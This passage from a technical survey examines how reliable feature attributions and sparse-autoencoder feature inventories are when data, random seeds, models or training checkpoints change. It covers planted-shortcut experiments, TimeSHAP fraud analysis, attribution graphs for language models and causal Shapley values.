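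In another study, which didn't involve a change over time, a decision tree used the properties to sort patients by how reliable the model's predictions were. The error rate was 3.7% in the safest group and 52.0% in the riskiest, compared with 22.4% for all test patients. Doctors could use a tree like this to decide when to disregard the model, even if nobody knows why it fails for the riskiest group.

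In the remaining study, on mechanical ventilation, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the first day of care and tested it on the second day of different patients. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 81.3%, which could have been due to the new day or the new patients. The ten highest scores all went to properties of the time series, led by breaks in the platelet count. They consider this plausible because platelet counts are a known indicator of prognosis, but a good predictor of outcomes does not necessarily explain why a model has become less accurate. A simple control is more convincing. When they tested the model on the new patients' first day, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the loss came from the change of day.

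## Experiments on neural networks: planted shortcuts, memory and retraining

Hospital records and economic series have named inputs, such as "general anaesthesia" or "retail sales", which an attribution chart can list. A neural network that reads an X-ray of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel. Suppose the network relies on a tag that one hospital places in the corner of its X-rays. The tag is in the data, but no single input represents it. The explanation is a map that highlights some pixels, so someone has to look at the right image, notice the highlighted corner and recognise what it means. Similar problems arise when the inputs are single words or long sequences of past events.

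### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in three image collections and tested whether explanations would reveal them. The networks had to estimate children's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognise ten breeds of dog. The planted signals were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each attached to a single class. For example, the tag "MGH" marked the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

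To check what a network had learned, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network "spurious" if this moved more than 85% of the images into the signal's class, and "normal" if none of the signals moved more than 10% into any class.

They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that passes only positive signals back through the network. For images with the tag, they compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated images, and they consider values above 0.75 high.

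In each table cell, the first number is for a network that relies on the tag and the second is for one that ignores it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

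Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm a visible shortcut if someone already suspects it. But the maps also highlight the tag when the network ignores it. For the dog images, gradients even score higher for the network that ignores the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. A better test is to add the tag to other images and rerun the network, which is how the researchers established whether it relied on the tag.

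The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. Blur is a property of a whole region, so a map that highlights the background doesn't show that the background's sharpness matters. The sepia-toned photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues describe pose the same problem.

To simulate a user who doesn't know about the shortcut, the researchers explained only images without it. They compared the maps of spurious and normal networks for the same images, because a user would have no reason for concern if the maps looked alike. For the tag, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 with three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation. The researchers concluded that the methods do not reveal unknown shortcuts.

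By their own scale, values of 0.32 to 0.42 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The shortcut may not be the reason, because two normal networks trained separately can also have different maps, and the main results do not include that comparison. An engineer who receives a single network also has no normal version to compare it with. If she looks only at images without the tag, the map has no tag pixels to highlight.

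Two other kinds of explanation had the same limit. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept defined by the user's example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when given examples of them, but the scores for clinical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal these shortcuts. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They ranked more tagged training images near the top when the test image had the tag, but the user has to know to choose such an image.

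### What users noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group of participants about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

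| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were given both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Differences of one point are hard to interpret, because participants with a warning but no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

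### Later tests, and shortcuts with nothing to highlight

The result in *Post hoc Explanations* is now old, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged it early on. *EDS* argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a common way to score how well different kinds of explanation do so.

Recent experiments still tend to start from a shortcut that the researchers know. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to the corner of some training images of dogs, then looks for its influence by explaining images of ships with the same patch. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps where shortcuts lie in an image, using sensitive attributes that the user specifies in advance. An engineer could use either method to check for a shortcut she already suspects, but neither addresses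 how she would come to suspect it.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) extends planted shortcuts to a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, and varies how often the shortcut matches the class. It evaluates training methods that use explanations to steer networks away from shortcuts. The test images are small pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds, so the results may not carry over to large vision and language models, for which there is little evidence.

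A network that classifies text can also rely on the absence of a word. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to sort ten-word sentences into two classes. Every sentence in one class contained the name "John". In the other class, a random word replaced it, so the only clue to that class was the absence of "John". The networks learned the task perfectly.

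The researchers explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and gives each word a share of the credit. In sentences with "John", nearly all the credit went to the name. In sentences without it, the credit was spread more evenly, with somewhat more at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replacement for "John". If "today" had replaced "John", a reader might see some credit on "today" but would not learn that the prediction depended on whether "John" was present.

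### Earlier events in a network's memory

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one event at a time and carries information forward in a set of numbers called its hidden state. Its output depends on the current event and on this memory of earlier ones. If an attribution method varies only the current event, it can't attribute any of the output to earlier events, even though they are in the recorded data.

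Suppose the memory after each event is half the previous memory plus the new event, and the output is the final memory. For the events 4, 0 and 1, the memory goes from 4 to 2 and stays at 2, so the output is 2. If all background values are 0, the attributions depend on what the method varies.

| What the method varies | Credit to first event | Credit to second event | Credit to third event | Output with nothing revealed |
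|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current event | none | none | 1 | 1 |
| The current event and the memory as one input | 1, shared with the second event | 1, shared with the first event | 1 | 0 |
| Every event | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the first event's contribution is part of the starting value, so the attributions add up correctly without it. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) uses the approach in the bottom row. The sequence is a matrix $X$ with one row for each feature and one column for each event, and a background matrix $B$ contains each feature's average in the training data. To calculate credit for events, the method runs the network on

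$$h(z)=XD_z+B(I-D_z),$$

where $D_z$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each revealed event and a 0 for each hidden one. Hiding rows instead of columns gives credit to features, and hiding single cells gives credit to one feature at one time.

Long sequences have too many coalitions to evaluate, so TimeSHAP divides the sequence into an older and a newer part, treats them as two players and moves the dividing line back in time. When the older part's attribution falls below a tolerance, the method treats all the events in that part as a single input. This can hide important events if some raise the output and others lower it by a similar amount, because the test uses only their combined attribution.

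Bento and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account. With a tolerance of 0.025, grouping reduced the median sequence length from 138.5 events to 14. The attributions also varied less between repeated runs. Their standard deviation fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, which is still large for anyone who wants to explain a single case.

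Across the sequences that the network flagged as fraud, the current event received 41% of the score on average and earlier events received 59%. A method limited to the current event would have given the current event 100%. In one sequence of 286 events, the current transaction received 0.001 of a score of 0.84. A change to the account settings four events earlier received 0.48, and the transaction just before the current one received 0.24. Fraud analysts recognised the pattern of a settings change, a login and then transactions.

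The bank's records don't include the theft of a password, only the traces it leaves. TimeSHAP assigns attributions to those traces, and the analysts supply the explanation. The client's age also received high attributions, so the researchers suspected unequal treatment. A later audit found more false alarms for older clients.

Even when every event is varied, the credit given to the past can depend on whether SHAP is marginal or conditional. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains two networks that predict patients' survival from repeated measurements. When one of them, Dynamic-DeepHit, was applied to liver disease data, marginal SHAP gave all the credit to the last time step. The paper's conditional version, which predicts each hidden value from the previous time step, gave more credit to the patient's history.

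They describe this concentration of credit on the last time step as a possible bias of marginal SHAP. But it could also mean that the network doesn't use the earlier measurements, since conditional SHAP can credit inputs that a model doesn't use. On simulated data with known attributions, conditional SHAP had half the error of marginal SHAP for the other network, DySurv (0.0032 against 0.0064). For Dynamic-DeepHit, it had twice the error (0.0273 against 0.0135), about the same as random noise (0.0265). The two versions gave different results for the liver patients with Dynamic-DeepHit, so the simulation gives little reason to trust the conditional result there. Changing the patients' earlier measurements and rerunning the network would show whether it uses them.

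### Variation between random seeds

Training a neural network involves chance because a random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, can determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two networks trained with different seeds can be equally accurate and still have different attributions. One therefore has to know how much attributions differ between networks from the same year before attributing a difference between last year's network and this year's to a change in the world.

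For *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained nine copies of a speech network for each of several tasks. The copies were right at least 99% of the time on average. For each recording, the researchers took the 20% of inputs with the highest attributions in each copy and measured how much these sets overlapped between two copies. The overlap was mostly below 60%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Integrated Gradients usually produced the most overlap, while LIME produced barely more than chance.

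Averaging the attributions within each word did not help. Agreement was much higher when the researchers removed whole words from the recording and the task was to recognise a spoken command. They suggest that such tasks leave little room for disagreement because they depend on specific words, whereas clues to a speaker's identity are spread throughout the recording. If so, some of the disagreement may arise because the networks really do use different clues. The researchers assume that equally accurate copies rely on similar features, so their experiment cannot separate such differences from errors in the explanations.

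Other studies found different amounts of variation:

| Study | Networks and data | Agreement across networks |
|---|---|---|
| *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) | neural networks on tabular data | average rank correlation of 0.552 between SHAP attributions |
| *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) | networks trained on gene data | a gene's percentile rank typically varied by 5 to 13 points with Integrated Gradients and 12 to 19 with DeepSHAP, against 28 by chance |
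| Loncour and colleagues | RoBERTa on the "John" task | nearly perfect correlation for sentences with "John", about 0.7 for the others |

The gene rankings are much more stable than chance, so variation between seeds does not make all attributions useless. But agreement isn't evidence of a meaningful explanation, since the correlation of 0.7 is for sentences in which the network's actual clue, the missing name, could not receive any credit.

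*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) examines recurrent networks that use weekly data from online courses. Changing the network's random seed produced large differences in feature importance, and possibly in how that importance changed from week to week. Changing the explanation method's seed had much less effect, so rerunning SHAP on one network would miss most of the uncertainty.

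Summarising the maps more coarsely can reduce the variation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps vary with the seed, but finds that correlations between the attributions of image regions are stable.

### Comparing training periods

A good test would train several networks on data from each period and compare how well their feature rankings agree within and between periods. Suppose networks from the same year have a rank correlation of 0.55, as in the tabular data. If networks from different years also have a correlation of 0.55, there is no sign of change, even though the rankings look very different. If the correlation between years falls to 0.2, chance in training can't fully explain the drop. Similarly, a network that keeps learning from new data should be compared with copies that continue to train on old data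 for equally long.

None of these studies runs this test on neural networks. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) defines explanation drift as one minus the rank correlation between a network's attributions for the same text before and after another pass through the training data. The same measure would work for yearly retraining, but we would need to compare networks trained from different random seeds to know how much drift is normal. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) treats drift as a fault to prevent while a network keeps learning, and ties the network's attention to fixed concepts. This could protect what the network has learned, but would be a mistake if the concepts were no longer related to the outcome.

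The closest studies of change over time use models other than neural networks. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) looked for fraud in card transactions with isolation forests, which use random decision trees to detect unusual cases. He trained one forest on the first 60% of the data and a separate one on each of four later periods. The inputs shifted, but he found no significant concept shift. To test an explanation, he replaced the five features it ranked highest with their medians and measured how much the forest's score changed.

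Explanations from the old forest still identified features that mattered to the new forests, but less accurately than fresh explanations did. Ozechi concludes that an explanation belongs to the model that produced it. This is good advice, but the loss of accuracy may have little to do with time. The loss did not grow from one period to the next, and random differences between the forests could explain it. Training a second forest on the original period with a new seed would show how large those differences are.

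*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) compares explanations across years of field trials. It varies the seed of the model that supplies the SHAP weights but keeps the regression coefficients fixed, so this check covers only part of the uncertainty. The paper notes that its results do not identify why the explanations differ between years.

### Explanations on unfamiliar data

A frozen network may receive inputs unlike any in its training data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects agreement between seeds. They trained models on matches from Europe's five leading football leagues to predict goal difference from 17 counts of events such as passes and saves. They used SHAP to explain the predictions for held-out league matches and for 17 matches of a Taiwanese university team.

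| Model | Agreement between seeds, leagues | Agreement between seeds, university |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.909 | 0.231 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.988 |

The two models were about equally accurate on league matches. Networks that agree on familiar data can still differ on unfamiliar data, because training does little to restrict their outputs there. Random forests' outputs level off outside the range of the training data, which may explain why the forests agree. They could still be wrong, and Tsai and colleagues did not report accuracy on the university matches.

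Tsai and colleagues interpret the instability as a sign that university football has no stable ranking of what matters. But the models were not trained on university results, so their explanations can't show what wins university matches. In the neural network's ranking, saves rose from eighth in the leagues to second at the university. Agreement between seeds was only 0.231, so another set of networks might have ranked saves quite differently.

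The small sample may also have contributed. Measuring agreement on 17 randomly drawn league matches would separate the effect of sample size from that of unfamiliar data. This is still the most direct evidence here that explanations become less reliable on unfamiliar data, but it concerns a change of competition rather than a change over time.

An explanation can also match a network closely yet be a poor guide to the network's accuracy on new data. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a network on house prices in middle-income areas, then trained a linear model to imitate it. The linear model predicted prices less accurately than the network within that income range, but more accurately in the tenth of the data with the highest incomes.

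Some explanation methods are themselves trained on data, so they can also fail when the data shifts. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test with a small network and an explainer trained on its internal activity. As the researchers moved the inputs further from the training data, the explainer became steadily less faithful to the network, although the network had not changed. Adapting the explainer to the new data restored almost all of the lost faithfulness.

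## Features learned inside language models: what an incomplete inventory misses

Attributing a language model's output to its input words shows which words mattered, but not what the network did with them. Researchers therefore also attribute outputs to patterns in the network's internal activity, called features, such as one that appears whenever the text mentions a living room. A second network must first learn these features, which are not inputs to the model, and the inventory it produces leaves part of the activity unexplained.

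### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the network represents each token by a list of numbers, called activations, that is often a few thousand long. Single numbers are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A concept then corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the whole list.

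A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few such directions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give its general form as

$$h=\sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,h+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $h$ has one entry for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $h$ to zero, so only a few features are active for any token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$, and either adds a penalty for active features or allows only a fixed number of them.

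The reconstruction is never exact. Writing $d_i$ for the direction of feature $i$ and $e$ for the error,

$$x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i h_i\,d_i+e.$$

If the output were a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of the activations, feature $i$ would contribute $h_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ and the error would contribute $w\cdot e$. Real networks are nonlinear, so researchers either approximate each feature's effect with gradients or remove the feature and rerun the network.

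### How an attribution graph passes credit along

Ameisen and colleagues also trace where each feature's activity comes from. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a network block's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can write to all later ones.

For each prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in, so that the total matches the original network exactly. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier tokens. What flows into a feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A source $s$ contributes

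$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to a target $t$, where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight that connects them. The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. An error node passes credit forward but has no incoming connections, so anyone who traces an output back to an error node has to stop there.

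Small errors add up over several steps. Suppose 80% of the influence on the output comes from one feature and 20% from an error node, while 75% of the influence on that feature comes from input tokens and 25% from an earlier error node. Then only 60% of the influence on the output (80% of 75%) traces back to the input tokens, and the other 40% comes from error nodes.

### A direction without a feature

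Suppose a network has only two activations. The first is 1 if the text is a contract and 0 otherwise, and the second measures how formal the text is compared with the average. The score for "shall" as the next word is twice the first number plus three times the second. The inventory has a feature that is active for contracts but none for formality. (The example leaves out the bias terms.)

To minimise the squared error, the contract feature writes a 1 in the first position and the average formality of contracts in the second. It writes (1, 0) if contracts in the autoencoder's training text are no more formal than other texts, and (1, 0.8) if they are 0.8 more formal.

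| Text | Activations | Score | Credit if the feature writes (1, 0) | Credit if the feature writes (1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formal contract | (1, 1) | 5 | feature 2, error 3 | feature 4.4, error 0.6 |
| contract of average formality | (1, 0) | 2 | feature 2, error 0 | feature 4.4, error −2.4 |
| formal letter | (0, 1) | 3 | feature 0, error 3 | feature 0, error 3 |

With (1, 0), attribution assigns the whole effect of formality to the error. With (1, 0.8), it assigns 2.4 of that effect to the contract feature, just as it credits a recorded input that is a proxy for an omitted driver. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, find this kind of merging in small constructed models and in autoencoders trained on language models. It happens when the network's concepts are correlated and outnumber the inventory's features, two conditions they consider almost certain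 to hold in language models. The merging gets worse as the inventory shrinks, and they trace it to the reconstruction error that training minimises.

Formality is inside the network, unlike an omitted driver, so a researcher can compute the autoencoder's error for every text, remove that error and see how the score changes. A larger autoencoder may also learn a feature for formality, but it will not learn one for a driver that affected neither the training text nor the prompt.

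Removing the contract feature would not reveal that it merges separate effects. Subtracting (1, 0.8) from the formal contract lowers the score by 4.4, exactly the credit the feature received. To find the separate effects, she would have to change the second number alone. This is easy with two activations but hard with thousands when nobody knows which direction to try.

### How much the error nodes carry

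Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. The largest inventory for the small model had 10 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and left an error of about 21.7%.

When the largest transcoder replaced the corresponding blocks of the small model, without the errors added back, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or completed with more than 80% confidence, so the figure applies to the harder cases.

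For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens with the cross-layer transcoder, and 39% traced back to error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the tokens. The two methods differed little (0.80 and 0.78) on a more lenient score, which gives partial credit for the explained inputs of each important node. The cross-layer version has fewer steps at which a path can end in an error node, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that its shorter paths may differ from those in the original network.

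These shares use the absolute size of each connection, so two large contributions that cancel each other both count in full. The shares also leave out whatever the method holds fixed, such as attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the network selected 1945, because that step depends on attention, and no error node marks the omission.

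The graph also leaves out inactive features. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answered a question about such a person, we would have to include this suppression, but the graph doesn't show the suppressed features. Attributions to words had a similar problem with the missing name "John" in the previous section's text classifier.

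### Would a larger inventory be complete?

In the example where the contract feature writes (1, 0), the error is the second activation. Missing directions would therefore produce an error that one can calculate from the activations with a linear formula. Engels and colleagues looked for such errors in autoencoders for three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder.

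The predictable part shrank as inventories grew, which suggests that larger autoencoders find some of the missing features. In the middle layers, the other part stayed about the same size as inventories grew by several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active features per token was fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that much of this part does not consist of undiscovered directions, so larger inventories of the same kind may never remove it. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. That difference is small for such a broad conclusion, but the part's nearly constant size also supports it.

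This remainder also affects what the model predicts. When Engels and colleagues inserted reconstructions into Gemma 2 9B, its next-token predictions got worse. They then added back one part of the error at a time, and each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

Retraining can also change the inventory without enlarging it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other inventory, with similar directions for both reading and writing. The two inventories shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each inventory had 131,000 features.

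The differences between networks in the previous section could reflect differences in what the networks had learned. Here the autoencoders all use the same network, so the variation comes entirely from the autoencoders. Many of the features they don't share are interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature's absence from one inventory is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

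Combining inventories fills the gaps only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one inventory still appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger inventories and grew with longer training. An older autoencoder design, which penalises active features instead of fixing their number, was more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an inventory is one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features that the network truly uses.

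### What interventions can check

Researchers can test attributions by intervening on the features involved, which they can't do for drivers missing from the inventory. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. This is good evidence that the last-digit path is separate from the others, although the exact digits are harder to explain. For example, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would suggest.

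Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but much worse many layers later. Most published checks changed groups of features together, at whichever layers gave the largest effect, so they are coarser than the graph.

Researchers can steer a language model fairly well with features that are a poor inventory of its concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions stay frozen during training, so the directions are never fitted to the model's concepts. In one set of results, the ordinary version explained 80.5% of the variance and the better frozen one 42.6%. In a test that edits the model's behaviour through its features, the scores were much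 closer, at 0.533 and 0.491.

### A fixed inventory on new text

People usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and the name may fit only those texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave an early warning of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied single neurons before sparse autoencoders were common in this field. They kept BERT, a 2018 language model, unchanged and switched the data. For one neuron, the most activating sentences from a question website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events or began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

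Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four data sets. The top sentences for random directions in the activations looked meaningful about as often as those for neurons (82% and 80% of sets). They explain that each data set occupies its own region of the activations and that similar sentences lie close together, so the top sentences in any direction tend to have something in common. They recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets.

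Sparse autoencoders aim to find directions with a single meaning, but their features can have narrower meanings than their names suggest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) changed the text while keeping Gemma 2 9B and its inventory of features fixed. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property of the text from the network's internal activity, on either selected features or the activations themselves. On eight data sets with shifted text, such as translations or altered names, the probes trained on features often did worse.

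One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature scored 0.99 on English text, where guessing would score 0.5, but only 0.64 on French prompts. It did not activate on the French translation of the phrase. The name "mentions of living rooms" had seemed accurate because everyone had checked it on English text.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested another explanation, that some selected features were irrelevant and had matched the training text by chance. Removing features that a language model classified as irrelevant raised the score by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on a logical entailment task. These gains were far smaller than the losses caused by the shift. Both kinds of probe start from the same activations, so the results suggest that the activations contained useful information that the selected features did not capture in the new text.

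Features did help uncover a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a data set of human and AI-written texts, the feature that best separated the two responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An engineer who did not suspect this shortcut could have learned of it from the feature's description. However, the researchers could also find it with an ordinary probe, by looking at which tokens activated the probe most.

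Unusual text can also shift attribution from features to error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model correctly refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes because the feature inventory failed to capture how the model processed them, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. This is a serious weakness for anyone investigating attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because such attempts often use unusual text.

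### A fixed inventory on a changed model

Developers often change a model after someone has trained an inventory for it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies frozen autoencoders to Gemma 3 1B after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. It covers four tasks and inventories of about 16,000 to 262,000 features. Because the autoencoders stay fixed, the study treats any change in a feature's activity as a real change in the network.

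That inference is sound, but the feature's name may not describe the change. Suppose that, in the contract example, fine-tuning adds a direction for deadlines to the model. The old inventory has no feature for deadlines, so the new direction appears in the error or alters the activity of the contract feature. A researcher might then mistakenly conclude that the model had become more sensitive to contracts. A frozen model has the same problem with an emerging factor, but here the researcher can measure the new error without waiting for outcomes.

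*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measures how this error grows when developers prune a model by setting some of its weights to zero. For Gemma 3 1B, the original inventory left 1.1% of the variance unexplained before pruning. Pruning half the weights raised this to 2.4% with a method called Wanda and to 7.7% with one that removes the smallest weights. The paper concludes that people who use Wanda can keep their old inventories, at least up to moderate levels of pruning.

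This advice may not extend to fine-tuning, because pruning mostly takes things away, while a fixed inventory is most likely to fail when a model learns something new. The change in error also needs to be compared with the error before pruning. For Gemma 2, the inventory left 26.7% unexplained before pruning, and removing 30% of the weights with Wanda raised this only to 28.3%.

Training a new inventory for the changed model lowers reconstruction error but may not make the features more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error on average than those for the base model, but their features were much worse at detecting AI-written text. Both the model and the inventory changed, so fine-tuning itself may have removed some of the useful information.

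### One inventory for several checkpoints

Researchers follow features through training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint makes the comparison unreliable. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, citing Paulo and Belrose, that separate inventories differ partly by chance, so a feature can seem to disappear even when the network has not changed.

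Crosscoders avoid this by learning one inventory for all the checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, run the same text through each checkpoint $c$ and compute

$$f=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr),\qquad \hat x_c=W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f+b^c_{\text{dec}}.$$

All checkpoints share the feature activities $f$, but each checkpoint has its own direction for each feature. If a feature is absent from a checkpoint, its direction there can shrink to zero.

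Bayazit and colleagues studied how three models learned to match verbs with their subjects. Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The researchers estimated how much removing each feature would harm the choice of verb at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the sum of that feature's estimates over all checkpoints. The table gives the resulting shares for three of Pythia's features.

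| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word part "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early feature responds to a string of letters, while the later ones respond to grammatical categories. Each row adds up to about 1, so the shares show when a feature mattered most but not whether it mattered more than another feature.

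Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed features in two small Pythia models and found that the rate at which new features appear falls about 40-fold in the first 1% of training. An inventory made at the earliest stage would therefore soon be out of date, while one made later in training should last longer.

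These studies follow a model as it learns from one body of text, so they do not test what happens when the world changes and developers retrain the model on newer text. A crosscoder could compare the old and new models, but it would need retraining with the new model included. It also has a limited number of features, so it can merge correlated concepts, as an ordinary autoencoder does.

A model's features may also change while its method stays the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, cites evidence that different components can come to carry out the same algorithm during training. If a feature fades between two checkpoints, researchers therefore need to test whether the model can still make the distinction the feature represented before concluding that it has lost that ability.

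## Methods that bring in outside causal knowledge, and how well they test

Researchers can learn what a feature does inside a network by changing it and rerunning the network, but to learn what a driver does in the world, they need information that neither the model nor its training data contains. Some methods get this information from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Others rely on an outside source of variation in one input, an assumed limit on the missing driver's strength, or an experiment.

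### Causal Shapley values

Marginal SHAP ignores the relations among inputs, and conditional SHAP treats every correlation alike. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead fill in the hidden inputs with the values they would take if someone set the revealed ones by intervention:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

This splits each input's contribution into two parts. The direct effect is the change in expected output from setting the input while the hidden inputs keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change caused by the input's influence on the hidden inputs.

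Suppose a model takes two inputs but returns only the second. Both inputs average 0, and for any given value of the first, the second averages half that value. In the case we want to explain, the first input is 4 and the second is 3, so the output is 3. If we knew only the first input, we would expect an output of 2. Several causal structures could produce this correlation between the inputs, and the attributions depend on which one is right.

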